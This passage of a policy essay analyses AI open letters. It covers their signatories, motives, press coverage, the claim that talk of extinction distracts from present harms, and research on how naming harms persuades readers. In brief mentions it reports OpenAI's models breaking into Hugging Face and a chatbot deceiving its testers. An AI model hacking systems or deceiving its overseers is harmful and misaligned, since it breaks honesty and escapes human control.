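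Signing carried little risk for many of these employees, because Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the letter. At Meta it may have taken more courage. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the petition, says that Mark Zuckerberg published an objection the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the more dangerous course. This put Zhao at odds with his own chief executive. He may not have known this when he signed, and a chief scientist is harder to punish than a junior engineer. All else being equal, a lawmaker should still give more weight to a name from Meta than to one from Anthropic.

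### How the choice of harms changes the list

These lists of signatories may differ because the texts name different harms. The Declaration names harms to children, work and faith, and teachers, unions and churches signed it. The extinction statement names none of these, and such groups are hard to find on its list. Weingarten's account partly supports this explanation. She said the institute's views were remarkably similar to her union's existing "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools, and a sentence about extinction would have had no such connection to her members' work.

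But the organisers also decided whom to ask. The Future of Life Institute sought out unions and churches and kept the large AI companies away. *Pacing the Frontier* was only for company staff, so a teachers' union could not have signed it, however many harms the statement named. A statement's demands also affect who signs. The Declaration includes criminal penalties for some executives, which would probably put off more chief executives than any harm it lists.

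People who signed more than one statement offer a better comparison. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, signed the Pause letter, the extinction statement and the Declaration. Suleyman and Stuart Russell signed the last two. Of the 20 people whom *Pacing the Frontier* displays most prominently, five were among the first 50 names on the extinction statement. Some researchers and executives seem willing to sign both broad and narrow statements, so a longer list of harms mostly affects who else signs.

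Signatories can also change jobs between statements. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as professors at Berkeley. By the time they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Dragan was a vice-president at Google and Song a vice-president at Meta. They had gained inside knowledge, but also a financial interest in how governments treat their employers.

A narrow text can exclude people who worry about AI for other reasons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry's speed, told AFP that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He worried more broadly about the kind of AI systems people were building. To win support from someone with these views, a drafter would need to name something besides extinction.

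### Qualified support and refusals

The extinction statement was short, but at least one signatory misread it. Two days after its release, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in the blog post *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He explained that he had taken the statement to put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk worth taking seriously without panic, and had overlooked the word "extinction" until headlines around the world repeated it. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

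Schneier's case shows that a signatory can misread even a 22-word statement, and that if a statement makes only one claim, someone who rejects it has no other part to support. Vardi could disagree with almost every line of the Pause letter and still point to parts he supported. But Schneier is one of hundreds of signatories, and nobody has surveyed the others as Struckman and Kupiec surveyed the Pause letter's supporters.

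Organisations can qualify their support in advance. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the largest US federation of unions, attached its own statement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The statement supported the "spirit" of the principles, added eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. A legislator who wants to know what unions would lobby for should read this statement before the Declaration. The signatory's exact name also matters. The federation and its technology institute are separate bodies, and the federation's name would have suggested far greater political reach. The Verge had to correct its article because the Future of Life Institute had told it that the AFL-CIO itself had signed.

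Signing next to an opponent is also much easier than working with one. Humans First, a campaign group, brought Trump supporters and left-wing organisers together in a New York church hall in March 2026. A month later it rebranded as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Joe Allen, one of its senior fellows, had been at the New Orleans meeting. The split is a reason not to assume that the Declaration's signatories will lobby as a group, though it does not invalidate anyone's signature.

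Some people refuse to sign because of who else has signed, or who wrote the text. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, said in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists had created the problem the Pause letter warned about, by promoting artificial general intelligence as a saviour until billionaires funded it. In Vice's *AI CEOs say AI poses risk of extinction*, researchers and ethicists similarly objected that the people who signed the extinction statement had caused many existing harms. Adding more harms to the text would not have answered either objection.

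A missing signature is harder to interpret than a public refusal. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and the Center for AI Safety noted this in its press release without giving a reason. They may have disagreed with the statement, or not wanted to appear alongside the other signatories. When Zuckerberg objected in 2026, lawmakers at least learned what he thought.

### The charge of industry self-interest

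Companies may sign warnings to shape the rules that follow. Critics fear that this will lead to regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as industry influence leading to policy that harms the public interest. By this definition, a self-interested signature is not in itself capture, because a company could support a rule that helps both itself and the public. Critics would have to show that the rule harms the public.

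Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the executives who signed the extinction statement had proposed rules for future rogue systems that would cement their own power. They warned against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, pushes countries to compete for the technology and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

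In the first argument, companies use fear to obtain regulation that suits them, while in the second, fear helps them avoid regulation. Both could be true of different rules, but critics have to say which rule they mean. Both arguments are also weaker when applied to signatories outside the industry. Of the first 50 people on the extinction statement, 30 did not work for an AI developer, and climate scientists such as Alan Robock had no obvious way to profit from it.

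*Pacing the Frontier* immediately met the same suspicion. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed accusations of regulatory capture and virtue signalling among the first criticisms, along with the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, which lent the critics some support. Lawmakers should therefore not treat the text as a spontaneous appeal from staff, although more than a thousand people still chose to sign it.

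The petition responds to the last complaint by citing the competitive pressure on any company that slows down alone. Zvi defended the petition by arguing that governments and companies must lay the groundwork for cooperation early, because if they wait until they need it, they will have only worse methods or none. This is a good reason to want government involvement, but it does not excuse the companies from doing what they can in the meantime. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, likewise wrote in his comment on the petition that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in.

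Critics also disagree about what the companies stand to gain. Some critics cited by Huxiu saw the signers as former leaders who had fallen behind and wanted to change the rules. After Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If people can accuse a company of self-interest whether it is ahead or behind, the accusation reveals little about why it signed.

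Karpf's main argument in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter post from the same day, is that the public cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself, however honest its leaders are. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make serious harm more likely, and is glad he said so. But Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns cannot be aligned with his interests. Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to delay the share sale.

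The Future of Life Institute tried to avoid the problem by keeping the large companies out of the Declaration's founding meeting and including a principle against their "undue influence" over the rules that govern them. This makes the charge of capture hard to sustain, even though Suleyman signed. It also means that fewer of the signatories have inside knowledge of the newest systems, which is the main strength of the employees' petition.

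A lawmaker can learn more by asking what a signatory's company would lose if the government did what the statement asks. Nobody can answer that for the extinction statement, and for *Pacing the Frontier* the answer depends on how governments would use the tools. A rule that froze every developer at its present level would protect the leader, while a fixed ceiling on capability would let the others catch up. Enforcement matters as much as the design of the rule. Amodei compared independent monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

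## How the press reports AI statements

Many lawmakers will first learn of an open letter from a headline, which has room for about a dozen words. The reporter or editor has to choose among the signatories, the demand and the harms, and must leave out most of a long list of harms.

### The Pause letter: Musk first, doomsday later

The first reports on the Pause letter, published on 29 March 2023, most often named Elon Musk in their headlines. The Reuters headline by Narayan, Hu and colleagues, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, combined his name with the demand and a general phrase about danger. The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* was almost the same. Musk also came first in O'Brien's *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT* (2023) for the Associated Press and Kelly's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for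 pause* (2023) for CNN. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) named him too, and Kahn (2023) began Fortune's report with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* and DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) did not name Musk in the headline.

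All seven of these headlines mention the letter's demand for a pause or a halt, but none mentions propaganda, jobs or extinction. Those that refer to danger use its phrase about risks to society, which could cover any of the letter's four questions. CNN and NPR quoted the words "out of control", which in the letter described the race between AI labs, but someone who saw only the headline could easily have thought they described the machines. O'Brien came closest to picking one harm, by asking in the opening sentence whether companies were rushing out technology that "could one day outsmart humans".

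The first reports therefore did not reduce the letter to a doomsday warning, but later commentary did so more often. Computing ran the headline *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, although the article's first sentence described a pause until better auditing was in place. New Lines Magazine quoted the letter's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control but left out the ones about propaganda and jobs. It also described the demand as an immediate halt to AI development, which is much more than the letter asked for.

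Musk's prominence probably contributed to this. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) covered a more optimistic letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing. The article mentioned Musk's warnings that AI might "go Terminator", contrasted the BCS signatories with the "doomsday predictions" of Musk and Sam Altman, and then quoted BCS on the pause letter that Musk had signed. A reader would naturally have taken the pause letter as another such prediction. Struckman and Kupiec observed that nearly all the attention went to a few well-known signatories, such as Musk and Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, and almost none to the rest, including those who did not expect an apocalypse.

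Even people who followed AI closely forgot what was in the letter. Two months later, Meyer wrote that critics had attacked it for drawing attention away from immediate risks such as the spread of propaganda, even though the letter's first question was about propaganda.

In September, six months after the letter's release, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) returned to the letter's demand for a pause, this time to report that it had failed. Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, told the reporter he was "pretty hopeful" about the coming UK summit on AI safety as the best remaining chance of slowing AI development. A specific demand gives journalists a reason to return to a statement, but also a simple way to judge that it failed.

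### The extinction statement: one harm and the industry

The extinction statement named only one harm, and reporters repeated it. Kevin Roose's headline in The New York Times and an early DW report both quoted the words "risk of extinction". Meyer's and Vice's headlines also used "extinction". Popular Science used "doomsday" instead in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, a headline that went on to suggest the warning was more hype.

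Because the warning named only one harm, reporters had little scope to change its message, but they could still choose whom to attribute it to. All five headlines attribute it to the industry: its leaders, its executives, Altman or "Big Tech". Vice's headline joked that the chief executives were trying to find the guy who did this. People who read only the headlines would not have known that most of the first 50 signatories worked outside the industry.

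### The Pro-Human AI Declaration: the alliance as news

Coverage of the Pro-Human AI Declaration concentrated on who had signed it. Dawn ran a report from the news agency AFP under the headline "Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI". In The Verge, Nguyen opened with the secrecy of the New Orleans meeting and the sight of church leaders sitting beside union representatives, and later called the range of signatories the broadest the reporter had ever seen on a single political document. Neither Dawn's headline nor The Verge's mentions a harm. Dawn's includes one demand, human control, which is also the first of the Declaration's five themes.

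The organisers had encouraged this emphasis on unlikely allies. Their press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), announced the coalition in its headline and called the group "remarkably diverse" directly underneath. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes its supporters as "a remarkably broad coalition" in the preamble. Reporters who led with the unlikely allies were accurately passing on the message the Future of Life Institute wanted.

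The release also seems to have determined which principles people heard about. It gave three examples: no legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives. When AFP described the Declaration's specific measures, it listed the same three in the same order. AFP also reported 34 principles instead of 33, which suggests the exact contents mattered little to the story. For a long statement, the examples in the press release may affect coverage more than the order of items in the text.

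An odd mix of famous signatories is apparently enough to get a headline about the coalition, however many harms the text lists. The signed sentence of the Statement on Superintelligence has one demand and no harms, and The Independent's headline was still about who signed it: *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance*. The headline also included the demand, opposition to "super-powerful AI", which is harder to do for 33 principles.

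The press was still covering the alliance six months after the Declaration. In *Scoop*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, would appear at an event with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. The headline described the three as uniting for "pro-human" AI. That was still the organisers' name for their movement, but readers could not tell from the headline what the three wanted anyone to do.

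### Pacing the Frontier: staff and a slowdown

Headlines about *Pacing the Frontier* gave both the number of employees and their request. Nolan's headline in Fortune said more than 1,200 AI workers were asking for Washington's help with a slowdown plan. The article's first sentence qualified this by saying the tools were for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Oana Stan's headline for The Next Web was closer to the petition's text, saying that staff were asking for a way to pace AI. The headline in the Chinese outlet Huxiu went further than the petition, saying that the employees demanded that AI put on the brakes, although they had asked only for help in building a way to slow it down.

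The employees feared that AI systems might start to design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. None of the three headlines included this fear, but Nolan explained it further down in the article and also connected the petition to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models earlier that month. When a statement gives only an abstract harm, reporters can evidently supply a concrete one from the week's news, and a legislator may then remember the petition as a response to hacking.

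The table counts what appeared in the headlines for the four statements.

| Statement | Headlines | With a specific harm | With the demand | Who appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 7 | 0 | 7 | Musk in 5; unnamed tech leaders or experts in 2 |
| Extinction statement | 5 | 5, counting "doomsday" | 0 (it had no specific demand) | AI industry in all 5 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 2 | 0 | 1 | Left, right and religious groups in 1; a secret meeting in 1 |
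| *Pacing the Frontier* | 3 | 0 | 3 | AI company staff in all 3 |

Seventeen headlines, mostly from large English-language outlets, are too few to establish how common each pattern was. Systematic studies of AI coverage usually address a different question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites research by Roe and Perkins on UK headlines to support the claim that alarmist coverage of AI often matches existential risk themes. That finding concerns AI news in general, so a drafter cannot use it to predict how reporters will cover a particular letter.

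### The distraction claim, premise by premise

Critics of the Pause letter and the extinction statement objected to such coverage. Their distraction claim is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Gizmodo argued that people who spend all their time on hypothetical problems will spend less on real ones. Nature argued that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

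Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the claim from articles and interviews as a formal argument. It has two premises:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they advocate self-regulation; it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
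2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would then count as a distraction. They concluded that the claim is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so their reasoning deserves a careful check.

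They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think, plausibly, that ChatGPT explains this better, since it attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. They also point out that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

Their treatment of the executives is less convincing. They note that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement, and that executives in tobacco and energy dominated policy debates long before AI, usually by playing risks down. But a varied list of signatories does not ensure varied coverage, and all five headlines about the statement attributed the warning to the industry. Nature's complaint about who dominates the conversation fits the coverage better than the list, although the coverage does not show whether the executives then obtained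 self-regulation.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. They cite Sundar Pichai of Google, who called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. The OpenAI complaint does not prove much, because a company could silence its staff about present problems while its chief executive talks about distant ones. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could distract people by talking only about abstract future systems and explicitly playing down current harms.

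The evidence that politicians have not forgotten present harms is stronger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. However, these are only records of what leaders signed, and California's legislators had also spent time on the vetoed bill.

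The second premise assumes that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, and that worry about extinction may lead people to consider many other ways AI could go wrong. They allow for some trade-offs, since someone worried about present harms might put money into removing bias from training data, which may do nothing about extinction. They conclude that distraction is possible but that nobody has shown it to be significant. This is a fair reading of the evidence they examined, but it is a weaker claim than saying there is no distraction.

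### What headlines did to readers' concerns

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the claim about the public. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

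The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts on a single topic: existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

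The next table shows how ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
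| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. The only result that suggests distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study. That fall is less than 5 percent of the length of the scale and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study found a small, non-significant rise instead. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no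 consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than the title of their article.

Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third study thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of both kinds about the same. Advocates of narrow statements therefore have little reason to fear that another story about extinction will make the public forget about misinformation or job loss.

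The experiments have an important limitation as a test of the distraction claim, because the ratings measure concern and the claim is mostly about attention. Asking participants how serious job loss would be reminds them of it, and someone can rate a harm as very serious without having thought about it for months. Critics worry about what people think of without a reminder, or what an editor puts on the front page.

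No group read a mixture of existential and immediate headlines either, so the results cannot show whether a drafter should put both kinds of harm in one statement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested the separate question of which messages persuade people.

### Attention before and after the letters

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's 2023 comparison of attention to present harms before and after that spring's warnings. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety camp, looked at Google searches, social media followers, grants and new policies. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more frequent after the warnings, and critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers faster.

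These increases could reflect the growing interest in AI after ChatGPT, so Grunewald used a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, but a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were close to zero. Grunewald regarded this as weak evidence, because something outside the model could have affected both kinds of search.

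Funding did not stop either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so one approved that August may reflect priorities from before the letters. The comparison also ends in late 2023, too early to detect a slow shift in funding.

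### Legislators' time

Neither the experiments nor the search data measure how legislators use their time. A voter can worry about extinction and deepfakes at once, but a committee has a small staff and a fixed number of hearing days, so work on one subject leaves less time for others. One subject could therefore distract legislators from another even if it does not distract the public.

The best evidence that existential risk displaces other AI harms from policy agendas is the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, described the summit as "aimed specifically at frontier AI", according to Axios. By Grunewald's count, three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and one was on democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think this is normal for an international meeting, just as a climate summit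 concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. That may be right, but only if other officials were working on the remaining harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, notes that existential risk had also reached the agendas of the White House and the European Parliament, but this does not prove that it displaced anything else there.

To test whether warnings about extinction distract legislatures from other AI harms, researchers would have to count hearings, parliamentary questions and staff assignments for each kind of harm, before and after a statement, and compare them with a legislature where the statement got little coverage. They would also need to know what the committee would otherwise have discussed. The critics would be right about that legislature if the hours spent on extinction would otherwise have gone to bias or child safety, and wrong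 if they would have gone to an unrelated subject or if the committee added extra sessions.

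## Whether naming more harms persuades more people

People who draft a warning about AI often know which harm will alarm their readers most, but whether they should also name others depends on how readers combine reasons. Psychologists have two main models of this. In one, readers add the reasons together, so every further harm strengthens the case, while in the other they average them, so including a less worrying harm weakens it.

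Suppose a reader rates loss of control at 9 out of 10 as a reason to regulate AI, and copyright infringement at 4. A statement that covers both will persuade this reader more than one about loss of control alone if the reader adds the ratings, for a total of 13, but less if the reader averages them, for a score of 6.5, even though the rating for loss of control hasn't changed.

A weaker harm can still make a warning more persuasive, however, in a fuller version of the model that also counts the opinion people held before reading. If this reader began with a lukewarm 2, and gives that opinion the same weight as each reason, loss of control alone produces (2 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5.5. Adding copyright lowers the result to (2 + 9 + 4) ÷ 3 = 5, but adding a harm rated 6 raises it to about 5.7. An extra harm helps if it rates above the reader's current overall view.

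Some readers may do neither and judge a warning by whichever reason they find strongest, so naming another harm cannot make it less persuasive to them. Moshe Vardi, who signed the Pause letter although he disagreed with almost every line, seems closer to this than to averaging.

Readers also disagree about which harm is most serious. A parent might rate harm to children at 9 and extinction at 4, while an AI researcher might reverse those ratings.

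| Reader | Extinction only | Both harms, added | Both harms, averaged | Both harms, strongest reason only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 4 | 13 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Researcher | 9 | 13 | 6.5 | 9 |

Suppose both readers average their scores for the harms a statement names. If people need a score of 6 to sign a petition, the statement with two harms gets two signatures and the narrow one gets only the researcher's. If they need a score of 8, perhaps because they are being asked to give up a weekend, the statement with two harms gets nobody and the narrow one still gets the researcher. So even if everyone averages, a longer list may work better for a drafter who wants mild support from many kinds of people, and a shorter one for a drafter who needs a few committed people.

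### The evidence for averaging

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which people make less extreme predictions about someone when they are given irrelevant facts along with relevant ones. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* gives the example of a student called Tom, whose study habits are good evidence about his grades. Readers give that evidence less weight if they also learn about his grandparents and his casual games of pool.

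The harms in an AI statement are seldom that irrelevant. A closer comparison is the presenter's paradox, which concerns relevant but mild items. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies in which people assembling a package included everything favourable, while people judging it averaged its parts. In one case, people rated a $1,750 scholarship as more generous than the same scholarship with a $15 book voucher. The effect also appeared with penalties, according to *Too much information* (2012), a summary of the research.

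People might judge a set of separate arguments differently from a single product or scholarship. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, tested this with real public campaigns. They showed 34 smokers either a US health agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. On a seven-point scale, smokers who read two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 on average, against 3.9 for those who read all ten. Of 34 other people asked to choose a campaign, 88 percent recommended the longer list. A test with 107 students and a list of reasons to vote produced a smaller difference in the same direction, 6.3 against 5.5. The samples were small, and only about 7 percent of the students who received the voting survey answered it, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

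The effect depends on how closely people read. In a third test, about exercise, the short list did better only among people who enjoy thinking hard. Weaver and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which students who had no personal stake in a university exam policy found nine bad arguments more convincing than three good ones, apparently because there were more of them. A long list of AI harms might therefore work better than a short one on casual readers but worse on careful readers, which legislative staff probably are. Psychologists have also suggested that having to justify a judgment encourages people to use all the information they have, which could make dilution worse for someone who has to brief a senator.

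Drug advertising is the most useful comparison for AI statements because drug advertisements also list harms. US regulations require them to include a drug's serious side effects and its frequent ones, many of which are minor. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people listened to a real commercial for an antidepressant, either complete or without the three seconds that mention three minor side effects. Those who heard the complete version judged the side effects to be less severe overall. They also remembered more of the serious side effects, so distraction doesn't explain the difference.

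Judged severity fell by a small amount on average, a little under 0.3 standard deviations, and people's direct ratings of the drug's attractiveness did not change significantly. A drafter could therefore make readers less alarmed by listing minor harms, without changing what they do. The order in which people read the side effects made no clear difference, so moving the minor harms to the end of a statement may not help.

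Changing the emphasis did help. When Sivanathan and Kakkar printed the serious side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, people judged the drug as severely as if they had seen only the serious ones. The Red Lines call creates a similar emphasis by explaining loss of control and only naming the other harms. If the drug results carry over, the call should keep most of the force of its main warning and still give other readers a harm they recognise.

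Averaging also depends on whether people can compare packages. Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* reports four studies in which people averaged when they judged one package alone but added when they saw two side by side. Someone who sees the Pro-Human AI Declaration on the news would average its harms, while an aide comparing it with the extinction statement might be impressed by the longer list. Other researchers reported in 2014 that people preferred bundles in side-by-side comparisons but were largely indifferent when judging one package alone. If so, including a weaker item would reduce a package's appeal less than the original studies imply, or not at all.

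Psychologists disagree about whether averaging explains dilution. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that extra facts weaken a prediction when they make a person less typical of the relevant category, and can strengthen it when they make the person more typical. On this account, whether an extra harm fits with the main one matters more than how serious it is. A report of a chatbot deceiving its testers might strengthen a warning about loss of control even though the harm is minor, while a paragraph on copyright probably would not.

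### The Seismic message test and its rivals

None of those experiments involved AI. The best-known test of AI messages comes from the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, with the communications agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. For it, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

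They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

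The jobs theme came first. The children theme also did very well, and its three messages had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk had the lowest average. In the results, existential risk was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics". One unusual message about AI as a therapist pulled down the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. With three messages per theme, a single badly written sentence can change the ranking.

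The method only ranks the six themes against each other, so it cannot show whether any of them, first or last, would move people to act. Warnings about jobs may not, because people in the researchers' focus groups cared a great deal about employment but seldom connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Every message was about one theme, so the test can show which harm to put first but not whether to name several.

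Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer. They present the test as validation of an argument that campaigns should start with everyday harms, and organisations that run public campaigns could benefit if funders accept that argument. The Seismic Foundation later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which takes that approach. But they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so a poor result for extinction was not obviously convenient for them. They also admit that they have no direct evidence that their psychological explanations, such as the idea that people avoid reminders of death, apply to AI.

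A larger British trial in 2026 had a similar result for extinction but a different one for jobs. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, had described the plan in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Different groups would read about different AI harms, and the researchers would record both what people said they would do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition. The trial included 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act that set environmental harms at 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

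The American test did not include environmental harm among its six themes, so it did not compare that theme with jobs. The British result may also reflect local anger about data centres, or a difference between the two countries. A drafter can conclude from the two studies that warning only of extinction is a weak way to get the general public to act, but not that warning about jobs is the best alternative.

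Surveys that ask about worry produce different rankings. *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s study for the website Clearer Thinking, asked Americans to rate 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. The longer *Study Report* dates the survey to October 2025, the same month as the Seismic test, which included none of those three as a theme. Only 2.4 percent of participants were more worried about themselves than about society, which counts against the argument that people respond mainly to harms that affect their own lives.

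The harm that worries people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found the most concern about AI-enabled warfare, and infers that warfare is the harm most likely to bring people onto the streets. But environmental harms topped Social Change Lab's index of willingness to act.

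Warnings about catastrophe did better in other tests. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk raised concern about it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia who each read one story about an AI risk. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it significantly more than statistical ones, and participants' ratings of vividness explained the difference. A long list has no room for anyone's story, whatever harms it contains, so a drafter may gain more from describing one case well than from adding five more categories of harm.

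These results do not show which harm is best to name in every statement. The participants were all ordinary adults, whereas the extinction statement was meant to change what experts and officials felt able to say. The theme that does best with the public may also lead to a different law from the one a campaign wants. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they accept that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

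### Bundling policies in the climate debate

Campaigners for broad statements sometimes point to climate policy. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (2020), Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes tested the idea behind the Green New Deal with a conjoint experiment, which asked people to judge hypothetical policy packages. The researchers varied the parts of each package at random, so they could estimate how much each part raised or lowered support for the whole. Climate packages gained public support when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee.

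This finding is about combining policies, which can offer people benefits that naming more harms does not. A tenant who has no interest in the climate can support the package for the sake of cheaper housing. If an AI statement mentions job loss, a worker learns that the signatories share the worry, but gets no job guarantee, retraining or severance pay from it.

The climate result is therefore better evidence for adding popular demands than for naming more harms. But a survey cannot show whether legislators would pass the minimum wage and drop the emissions target.

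### What the Future of Life Institute's poll measured

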